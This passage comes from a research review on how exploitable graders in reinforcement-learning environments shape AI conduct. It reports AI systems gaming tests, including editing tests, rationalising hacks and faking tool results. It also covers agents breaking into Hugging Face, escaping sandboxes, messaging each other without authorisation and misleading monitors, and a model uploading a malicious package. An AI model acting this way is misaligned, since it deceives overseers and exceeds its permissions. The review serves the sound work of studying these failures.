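They also tried rewarding good conduct during the same run. Questions about the rules, graded by the constitution judge, made up about a quarter of the text generated at each step. Comparison runs used ordinary chat requests instead. The rule questions did not reduce hacking on the impossible coding tasks. On *School of Reward Hacks*, however, the two models hacked on 26% and 24% of prompts, compared with 37% for both when trained with ordinary chat. This fits the argument from reward coverage, since practice at honest conduct in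 conversation improved conduct there but not on the coding tasks.

### The same models in ordinary coding environments

To see how much of the hacking came from the flawed graders, Khursheed and colleagues also trained the two character-trained models for 50 steps on ordinary bug-fixing tasks. These environments restored the original tests before grading, so editing them could not earn a reward. The table shows how often each model hacked on the LiveCodeBench problems and how often it lied on MASK, a test of honesty.

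| Model and training | Hacks on impossible tasks | Lies on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules, before coding | 0.5% | 18.6% |
| Assigned rules, ordinary coding | 0.5% | 25.2% |
| Assigned rules, hackable coding | 52% | 29.4% |
| Value-grounded, before coding | below 6.4% | 18.2% |
| Value-grounded, ordinary coding | 6.4% | 22.7% |
| Value-grounded, hackable coding | 13% | 20.0% |

For the assigned-rules model, reinforcement learning on code did not by itself lead to hacking on this test. The evidence from the value-grounded model is weaker. The test has 204 tasks, so 6.4% is about 13 hacks and 13% is about 27. The lower figure comes from a single run. On the impossible repository tasks, training on ordinary coding reduced hacking below its starting rate in both models.

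The contrast is good evidence that a coding environment's effect on conduct depends on whether its grader is sound. It doesn't completely isolate the grader's effect, because the hackable collection also contained other kinds of task. Ordinary coding still raised the assigned-rules model's hack rate on *School of Reward Hacks* from 23% to 30%. Restoring the tests closes one route to an undeserved reward, but other weaknesses may have remained.

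### Effects on honesty, preferences and reasoning

On MASK, lying increased in both models after ordinary coding, and in the value-grounded model it increased more than after hackable coding. Coding training of either kind may weaken honesty, perhaps because the graders never checked for it. That would fit these results as well as cheating teaching lying would. Researchers who used only the hackable environments might have concluded that cheating was the cause.

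Khursheed and colleagues also placed the models in simulated situations where they could take seriously harmful actions, such as leaking confidential documents. The models took such actions slightly more often after training on hackable coding. After ordinary coding, the rates were 7.0% and 3.0%, no higher than before, so the small increase seems to depend on the flawed rewards. The rate of extremely misaligned answers to unrelated questions stayed at or below 0.5% after every kind of training.

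The stated preferences changed too. After character training, the models had almost always chosen the American option. After ordinary coding, they chose it in 59.5% and 77.0% of cases, although no task involved America, so some dispositions evidently drift during any further training. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived, but not in every run. After hackable coding, one assigned-rules run chose a listed cheese in 359 of 360 questions, while the other did so in 46.4%.

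The clearest results on reasoning come from an experiment with a different flawed reward. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain language. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in mathematical form, compared with 60% for the character-trained models. After 120 steps, the character-trained models did so nearly as often as the original model.

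The character-trained models began 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, for instance because a crime was not violent. The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers. The trained models had therefore kept the rules in some form but had learned to reason around them. Putting the constitution back in the prompt lowered the rate of harmful answers, but most of the effect remained.

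In the same experiment, the models still refused almost all the plain requests, so a reward can tie misconduct to a narrow cue. However, the training had penalised the broader behaviour, which hackable coding environments don't normally do.

The researchers tested whether other language models could spot the coding hacks in the transcripts. On the repository tasks, these monitors caught fewer hacks by the character-trained models than by the original model. The difference disappeared on the 70 tasks that every model had hacked. Character training had mainly changed which tasks the models hacked, and there is little sign that it made them better at disguising a given hack.

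### Whether the model has permission to hack

The wording of a training prompt can change what a model learns from exploiting a flawed reward. If the prompt says that bypassing the tests is acceptable in this exercise, the model can use the exploit and still be following instructions. Without that permission, the model is rewarded for ignoring what the user wanted. Researchers call the deliberate use of such permission inoculation prompting.

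Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether training on documents at an earlier stage could have the same effect. This would help a developer who can't control how others train the model later. The experiment used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The prompts contained hints about the available exploits.

The measure of wider misconduct was the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model tried to draw out behaviour such as deceiving a user or helping with misuse. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for a violation.

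Misconduct rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models trained with prompts that permitted hacking also hacked, yet their misconduct scores stayed close to those of the non-hacking models. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of the environment with the weaknesses patched, and misconduct did not rise in these models either. Because this version used the same programming problems, it is a cleaner test of the effect of grader soundness than the ordinary coding environments in the gpt-oss-20b study.

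Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged in debate, and approved of its own exploits more than the original model did. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so if the documents had no effect, the chance that the four highest scores would all come from the runs with documents is 1/126, or about 0.8%.

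The documents had already raised the score in the blackmail scenario before reinforcement learning, but the difference between the two groups remained when the researchers left that scenario out. More practice at hacking does not explain the difference either, because both sets of runs ended up hacking in nearly every attempt, which left almost no further training signal.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the original model already associated hacking with misconduct and that the documents were too weak to override that association. In a second test, they wrote documents linking hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, a link the original model did not make. After learning to hack, the model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Documents can therefore influence what a model learns from hacking, but the two sets of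 documents differed in subject and size as well as in whether the association was new.

A model's stated opinion of hacking poorly predicts what it will learn from hacking. Whether it helps to permit hacking in the prompt is less certain. In a replication that Jose and Stastny cite, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using five prompts that all described the exploits but ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. They scored the models' programs with a weak grader during training and used a stricter one only for checking. Pass rates rose under the weak grader and stayed near zero under the strict one. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it.

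Under the prompts that opposed hacking, the models often left the exploit out of their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate. One model could still identify the methods as hacks when asked, yet it described its own use of them as a way of preventing hacking. Combining a prohibition with an exploitable grader may therefore reward attempts in which the model disobeys and rationalises doing so. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues did not measure wider misconduct under the five prompts, so it is unknown whether models that hack despite a prohibition behave worse in other settings than models given no instruction about hacking.

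### Exploits outside programming tests

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, an ICML 2026 paper, examined four kinds of loophole. Models could earn reward by behaving safely only in situations that resembled tests, by copying text to raise an automatic score, by altering an exposed score, or by overstating their confidence in their answers. They often learned these exploits while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who checked only the usual benchmarks could miss the problem.

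The exploits transferred to other tasks in structured but limited ways. Training taught more than a single trick but less than a general willingness to cheat. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b's hacking spread to other coding tests but much less to writing tasks. Other models also picked up the exploits by imitating a model that had learned them, so laboratories that reuse old rollouts could pass on exploits.

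Thaman measured exploits in finished models, so the results are less direct evidence about training. Thaman's benchmark contains multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. Each task can be solved honestly or through shortcuts, such as skipping required steps or reading information meant for the grader. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% across thirteen models from 2024 and 2025.

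The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, exploited the tasks in 13.9% of cases, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6%. The gap was similar in all four kinds of task, which suggests a tendency broader than any single exploit. But DeepSeek-V3 had also been trained to act as an assistant, which could account for its low rate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

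Thaman also made the honest route longer without adding new exploits. The median number of tool calls in successful honest attempts rose from 12 to 23, and all 13 models exploited the harder tasks more often. Claude Opus 4.5, which never exploited the standard tasks, reached an exploit rate of 1.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%. If models behave the same way during training, an exploitable grader does the most harm on the hard tasks in a mix, where honest passes are rare.

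Simple repairs to the test environments, such as restricting file access and verifying each step, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed, at 82.8% against 83.2%. The repairs removed opportunities for exploits but did not change the models. In a training environment, the same repairs would also reduce how often exploits are rewarded.

### When reasoning hides a change in disposition

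A study can also find little spread because its tests miss it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models to imitate medical advice and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The study shows how much the testing method can matter, but it is only indirect evidence about flawed environments because the models were fine-tuned on examples, with no reward or grader.

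Each version of a model twice answered 180 questions about self-interest, such as whether it would accept more resources or access than its task needed. The difference between the two sets of answers showed how much the results varied by chance. Kaplan compared each version's share of acceptable answers with that of the same model trained only on correct advice. The table gives the change in that share, in percentage points, for Qwen3.5-9B, which can answer with or without reasoning first.

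| Harmful share of training answers | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, Kaplan found no change up to a harmful share of 75%, using a test that could detect a change of about three points. With reasoning off, the same weights gave much worse answers. The model's internal activations also shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide part of the change, so the model thinking the question through and rejecting a bad answer cannot be the only reason the change was hidden.

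Khursheed and colleagues ran most of their tests on gpt-oss-20b at its medium reasoning setting, so the model's reasoning may have hidden larger changes outside coding than the small ones they found. Repeating the tests with less reasoning would help show whether it did.

### Why some studies find more spread than others

| Study | Training | Where conduct changed | Limits on the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
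| *School of Reward Hacks* | Imitation of exploitative answers | New kinds of hacking and some unrelated harm | Unrelated harm appeared only in some cases |
| Jose and Stastny | Reinforcement learning with incorrect tests | Deception, misuse and sabotage scenarios | Little change when the prompt allowed hacking |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in hackable coding environments | Other coding tests, with and without tools | Small changes outside coding |
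| *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* | Reinforcement learning with four kinds of loophole | Some other tasks, and models that imitated the first | Transfer was limited |
| Kaplan | Imitation of harmful medical advice | Self-interest and harmful requests | Reasoning hid most of the change |

Model size may help explain why misconduct spread further in some studies than in others. Among the reinforcement-learning studies that measured conduct far from coding, it spread more widely in a model with 70 billion parameters than in one with about 20 billion. Kaplan cites an earlier fine-tuning study by Chua and colleagues that found much weaker effects in a model with 8 billion parameters than in one with 32 billion. Larger models may associate cheating more strongly with other misconduct, so training that rewards one could encourage the other. But the 70-billion and 20-billion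 models also differed in model family, training environments and the tests used. None of these studies varied size alone while training on flawed rewards.

Models may also learn different things from imitation than from reinforcement learning. An imitated answer can include signs of bad intent along with the exploit, and the model learns to reproduce both. GRPO reinforces only what distinguishes passing attempts from failing ones, which might narrow what the model learns. Jose and Stastny found that reinforcement learning can still have wide effects. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also reports that, in several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning persisted more than those learned by imitation. Results from imitation are therefore an unreliable guide to how broadly and how persistently a flawed environment affects a model.

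Chance matters a lot in reinforcement learning because a model has to find an exploit before training can reward it. In some of Jose and Stastny's runs without the documents, the model never learned to hack, although the tasks and weaknesses were the same as in runs where the same model did. A developer who trains once in a new environment and sees no cheating has therefore learned little about whether the environment's grader is sound. Imitation depends less on chance because it supplies the bad examples from the start. When Kaplan repeated some of the fine-tuning with a different random seed, the results agreed within their margins of error.

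## Observation of production models

Outsiders can test commercial models without knowing the mixes they were trained on. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also began to publish some findings from their own training records. This evidence covers much larger models than the public experiments do, but it usually lacks a control group.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

If a mix improves several skills together, models that do well on one benchmark should also do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis from late 2025, looks for such patterns with principal component analysis. The method uses a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining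 variation and is uncorrelated with the first. If the benchmarks were unrelated, no component would account for much more of the variation than the others.

Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It estimated each missing score from the scores of the five most similar models, which may strengthen patterns already in the data. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the dozen largest ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so it works much like an overall average.

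Epoch AI ran the same analysis on random data of the same shape to see which components were more than noise. Only the first component was clearly larger than its random counterpart, while the second was borderline. The second component gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

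This profile fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agentic coding. It may reflect the company's environment mix, but developers also differ in their pretraining data, how they train models on images, and model size, any of which could produce the same profile.

### Why correlated scores don't prove shared training

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor, both of which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving that ability improves them all. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and the scores rise together because customers want all of those skills.

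A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that coding environments improve only coding and mathematics environments improve only mathematics, but every developer buys more of both each year. A model's score on each skill is then a general level, set by how much its developer could spend, plus a part specific to that skill. If V is the variance of the general level across models and N the variance of each specific part, the correlation between the two skills is:

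V ÷ (V + N)

With V = 4 and N = 1, the correlation is 0.8, although neither kind of training helps the other. Among models released within a few months of each other, V might be only 0.25, which would lower the correlation to 0.2.

In a separate analysis of real scores, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. It also warns that benchmarks covering long periods correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. One way to approach this problem is to include time in the analysis, as Krakauer (2026) does in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* for 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025.

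Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised environments may be stronger evidence, although they could buy such environments and still get wide transfer. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained on, but outsiders don't know what would qualify when the training data is secret.

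### A time horizon that depends on how cheating is scored

Test scores also depend on how a model behaves during the test. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a prohibited method. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

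| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

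This finding also complicates the factor analysis, because part of the correlation between benchmarks could come from a disposition to exploit tests instead of a shared skill. A model with this disposition will score higher on every benchmark with a weakness, and if the graders miss the exploits, the gains will look like general capability.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Training on exploitable graders could explain this, but so could a greater ability to find weaknesses. METR thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect the rate. A lower rate in a later model might only mean that the model had learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve the published text under a confidentiality agreement, but METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

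### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a given software vulnerability to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an internal server for software packages, and that about 700 joined the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release accounted for about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol for most or all of the rest.

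Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the named vulnerability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

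Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without using the vulnerability. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained each flag. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

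OpenAI gives the simpler explanation that the agents were looking for solutions online. The difference matters for training because studying the scorer is a more general habit than looking for solutions online.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contain faked tool results. They made little effort to falsify their written reasoning. METR suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about graders reading it, since OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, but the agents could also have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper. If training was the cause, the agents learned to adapt their behavior to what graders could see.

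METR's evidence also has weaknesses. Three people examined about 1,300 very long transcripts over six days at OpenAI. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of the reading and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What OpenAI found in its training records

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the main evidence comes from OpenAI. The company used language models to review the written reasoning, actions and outputs from past training runs. It found that cheating had increased over the runs that produced the models involved in the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the part of the system that held the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded the copy.

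Attempts to probe the surrounding computer system also became more common during one of the runs. One agent had to publish a post with a specified update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to change the time directly, and again received a reward. OpenAI had not asked for this behaviour, and it was not in the instructions, but the agent found no other way to succeed.

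OpenAI also found improvised messages between agents. In May, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note on the package server asking others to upload it. During the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. The research model that led the July attack had trained during a period when agents were already communicating through the server.

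OpenAI trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes the habit began as transfer from this skill, with models cooperating through other channels when the tool was unavailable. If so, environments with sound graders can also contribute to misconduct, because they may reward a useful skill without teaching models when not to use it.

In a later test, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a deployed model) could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Agents' behaviour in a bare test environment is therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see the same behaviour.

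### How far the records establish a cause

OpenAI's records show that some training environments were faulty, that agents earned rewards by exploiting them, and that this behaviour became more common during training, but not that these rewards caused the attack. A model that gets better at hacking will find more weaknesses even if it is no more inclined to exploit them. To separate skill from inclination, OpenAI could train from the same starting point with the faulty tasks repaired and then repeat the ExploitGym test.

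OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. A reader commenting on a Planned Obsolescence essay by one of METR's investigators suggests a broader explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. If so, almost any environment that rewards success could strengthen the tendency, and repairing the graders would not be enough. The Decoder reports that METR had called for investigations into how training produces the motives behind such incidents before it published its findings.

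### Anthropic's account of its own environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour if a model can cheat in them or can't solve them without cheating.

In one of its examples, a habit learned in some environments of a production mix spread to others. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The company traced this to environments whose prompts did mention one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

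By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software around them and flagged more than 10% of the environments in the mix for exploitable rewards, broken tasks or wrong settings. That figure is a share of environments, so the faulty ones could have made up a larger or smaller share of training. Some faulty environments stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

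Anthropic then tested its claim by training a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. The comparison is closer to a controlled experiment than anything in OpenAI's report, because Anthropic also ran similar simulations on the model before this training. But the training used a much higher concentration of faulty environments than a normal mix would. Training a second copy on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would show more clearly how much the faults affected the model's behavior.

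### Where Anthropic found no single cause

Faulty rewards don't explain everything Anthropic observed. In a later assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the model had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence that it was on the real internet as part of a simulation so that it could continue its task.

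The company had reported milder cases in its system cards, documents on a new model's abilities and risks. Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's running processes for user credentials.

Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause. Reinforcement-learning transcripts contained examples of it, but their rate did not increase during training, which suggests the environments were not directly rewarding it. This differs from OpenAI's findings on cheating and probing. Adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

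To compare model versions, Anthropic simulated two kinds of situation. One was a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its permitted targets. The other consisted of ordinary technical tasks that the model could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. The table shows the share of runs with misconduct:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
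|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking drives the differences in sandbox escapes and that removing exploitable environments helped the newer models. The right-hand column fits that explanation, but the left-hand column doesn't show the same improvement. The rank correlation between the columns is zero, so models more willing to leave the sandbox did not tend to be more willing to cause severe harm. The two tendencies may depend on different parts of training. This is weak evidence, because there are only eight models and Anthropic doubts that its tests can rank them precisely. The models that took harmful actions in the hacking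 exercise had also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

Anthropic says that an early version of Opus 4.6 trained on a significantly different set of environments, but other parts of training also changed between versions. Both companies also rely on language models to find misconduct in transcripts. One of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A low rate of misconduct in the training records could therefore mean that the monitors were misled.

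### The pauses and the shelved release

The companies' responses to the incidents also indicate how seriously they take environments as a source of risk. After its incidents became public in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause. Anthropic used the time to build a classifier that detects attempts to escape from an environment. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review and others a better classifier.

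The pause was partly a containment measure, since a capable model can do damage during training even if the training teaches it nothing harmful. The April freeze and the February rollback are better evidence that Anthropic sees environments as a source of bad habits. Both interrupted work on commercially valuable models before the July incidents put the company under public pressure.

OpenAI's pauses had more to do with security. In August it announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Many training and testing jobs for its Astra models remained on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. The company paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, after tightening its security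 and cutting off internet access (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models without live internet access. This also changes what models can practise, because tasks that would have used live websites must use stored or simulated copies, which limits their realism.

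OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face incident show that it also considers its training rewards part of the problem. It intends to use reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour across its reinforcement learning, reduce the exploitation of weak graders, and set thresholds for intervening during a training run. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much the environments contributed to the problem.

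OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what work it had done. Customers would notice both faults, so the cancellation doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model for misconduct customers couldn't see. On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*).

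## Whether the choice of environments can serve as a safety measure

In 2020, before chatbots existed in their present form, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made an early case for changing the structure of training environments to make AI safer. He expected developers to build advanced AI by training many agents together in open-ended simulated worlds. He thought much of an agent's behaviour would then come from its interactions with other agents, and better graders would do little to make it safe.

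In his main example, a planner gets detailed instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. A worker shares the planner's reward but never sees the instructions, only short commands and feedback. The instructions change partway through, and each worker trains with many planners. A worker that pursued a fixed goal would do badly after the change, so training should favour workers that keep following the planner. Whoever generates the environments has to ensure that, for every unwanted goal a worker might learn, there is some environment where following the planner earns more reward than pursuing that goal. Moving the coin in CoinRun addresses goal misgeneralization in the same way.

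Ngo was unsure that this approach would work, because a worker might learn to obey artificial planners but not people. He also suggested that tasks requiring large-scale coordination would make agents more obedient, but OpenAI's later experience is a reason for caution. The company believes that its agents' unauthorized messages began as transfer from training in collaboration, so rewarding cooperation does not ensure that agents cooperate only through approved channels.

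Current proposals mostly keep the ordinary environments and change which ones enter the mix. A developer could:

- repair or exclude environments that reward misconduct
- add environments that reward honest and restrained conduct
- favour environments for skills useful to safety work, such as alignment research, monitoring and forecasting
- leave out environments for dangerous skills

### Repairing or excluding faulty environments

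Fixing exploitable environments has the most direct experimental support. When Jose and Stastny trained models on a patched version of their exploitable tasks, misconduct did not rise. A model that Anthropic trained on 80 exploitable environments attacked other systems in a simulation, while Anthropic's production models never did so in the same simulation.

But screening a large mix will miss some faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, close to the share Anthropic flagged. A screen that catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones would leave 10 faulty environments among 865, or 1.2%. The influence of those 10 could still grow during training as the model finds exploits in tasks it can't solve honestly.

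Excluding an environment is quicker than repairing it, but it can make the mix easier. In Thaman's tests, models exploited tasks more often when the honest route was longer, so a developer who dropped every environment in which a model had cheated would tend to lose the long, hard tasks. Repairing the environments keeps those tasks but requires writing and testing a new grader.

Developers can also look for faulty environments during a run by tracking how often a classifier detects hacking. If the rate rises, they can find the environments the model was training on at the time, repair them and restart from an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic did something similar when it discarded three days of training in February 2026. This works best if the classifier is not used in the reward, because a model penalised for detected hacking may learn to hack in ways the classifier misses.

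Other safety measures are still needed even when graders are sound. Both models that Khursheed and colleagues studied lied more often after ordinary coding training, and Anthropic could not trace its models' biased reasoning to any reward. If graders don't score a good habit such as honesty, fixing other faults in the graders won't protect that habit.

### Adding environments that reward good conduct

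The largest published test of this proposal comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement-learning mix with conversations that reward 15 traits, including honesty, expressing uncertainty, avoiding unnecessary risk and corrigibility (staying open to correction by people).

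A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one trait and one of twelve domains, such as law, education or engineering. If the trait was planning that takes possible harm into account, the model might write about a patient coming off a medicine or an engineer updating the firmware on critical equipment. It had to include a difficulty, such as conflicting interests or uncertain facts, so that neither a generically helpful answer nor a flat refusal would be enough. Each conversation came with its own criteria for good and bad answers.

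The comparison model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing, but entirely on the standard mix. On new conversations of the same type as the added ones, it scored 0.406, while the model trained with the added conversations scored 0.607. The researchers then compared the two models on 53 public and internal evaluations of deception, reward hacking, safety and health, all built independently of the added conversations.

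| Conduct training and tests | Evaluations improved | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Many domains, all independent evaluations | 44 of 53 | +9.1 |
| Many domains, evaluations using real user traffic | 14 of 16 | +3.6 |
| Health only, evaluations outside health | 17 of 19 | +11.3 |

Of the 53 differences, 30 were statistically significant improvements and three were significant declines. The model also became less deceptive when using tools, although the added conversations did not train tool use.

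The health-only run is the clearest evidence that good conduct can transfer. The added 5% consisted of health conversations, yet the model's score for avoiding hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. It also gained 3.7 points on a general misalignment test, but that could easily have been chance. When the researchers instead left health and science out of the added conversations, the model still improved on health evaluations.

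Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that the spread occurs because training changes traits of the assistant persona a model has learned to play, so training it to answer medical questions honestly would strengthen its honesty elsewhere. Correlations between conduct evaluations give this idea some support. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the mean rank correlation was 0.107, and the first principal component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. In the earlier analysis of skill benchmarks, the median correlation between categories was 0.68. The two analyses used different models and tests, but conduct seems much less unified than skill, so one good honesty score is weak evidence about a model's restraint.

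The coding result also seems to conflict with the finding by Khursheed and colleagues that training on questions about a constitution did not reduce hacking on impossible coding tasks. Their other environments rewarded hacking throughout the run, so the conduct training had to counteract a direct incentive to hack. OpenAI's standard mix may have rewarded hacking less, and OpenAI also used a different model and different rewards. If the competing reward explains the difference, good-conduct environments will work better alongside repairs to the environments that reward hacking than as a substitute for those repairs.

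Conduct tasks with a nominal share of 5% can also have more than 5% of the influence on training. Scores based on several criteria rarely tie, while pass-or-fail groups often tie and so produce no signal. If nearly every group of conduct conversations produced a signal but only half the other groups did, as in the worked example of mathematics, coding and office work, the effective share of the conduct tasks would be about 10%.

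### Other explanations for the gains

To check whether the improvement came from the added conversations rather than from rewarding the traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The comparison is close to a direct test of the reward-coverage argument, because the prompts stayed the same and only the grading changed. Prompts about honesty or safety are therefore not enough to make an environment useful for improving a model's conduct.

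Refusals explain some of the change but probably not most of it. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the conduct evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in ordinary chat conversations. When the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

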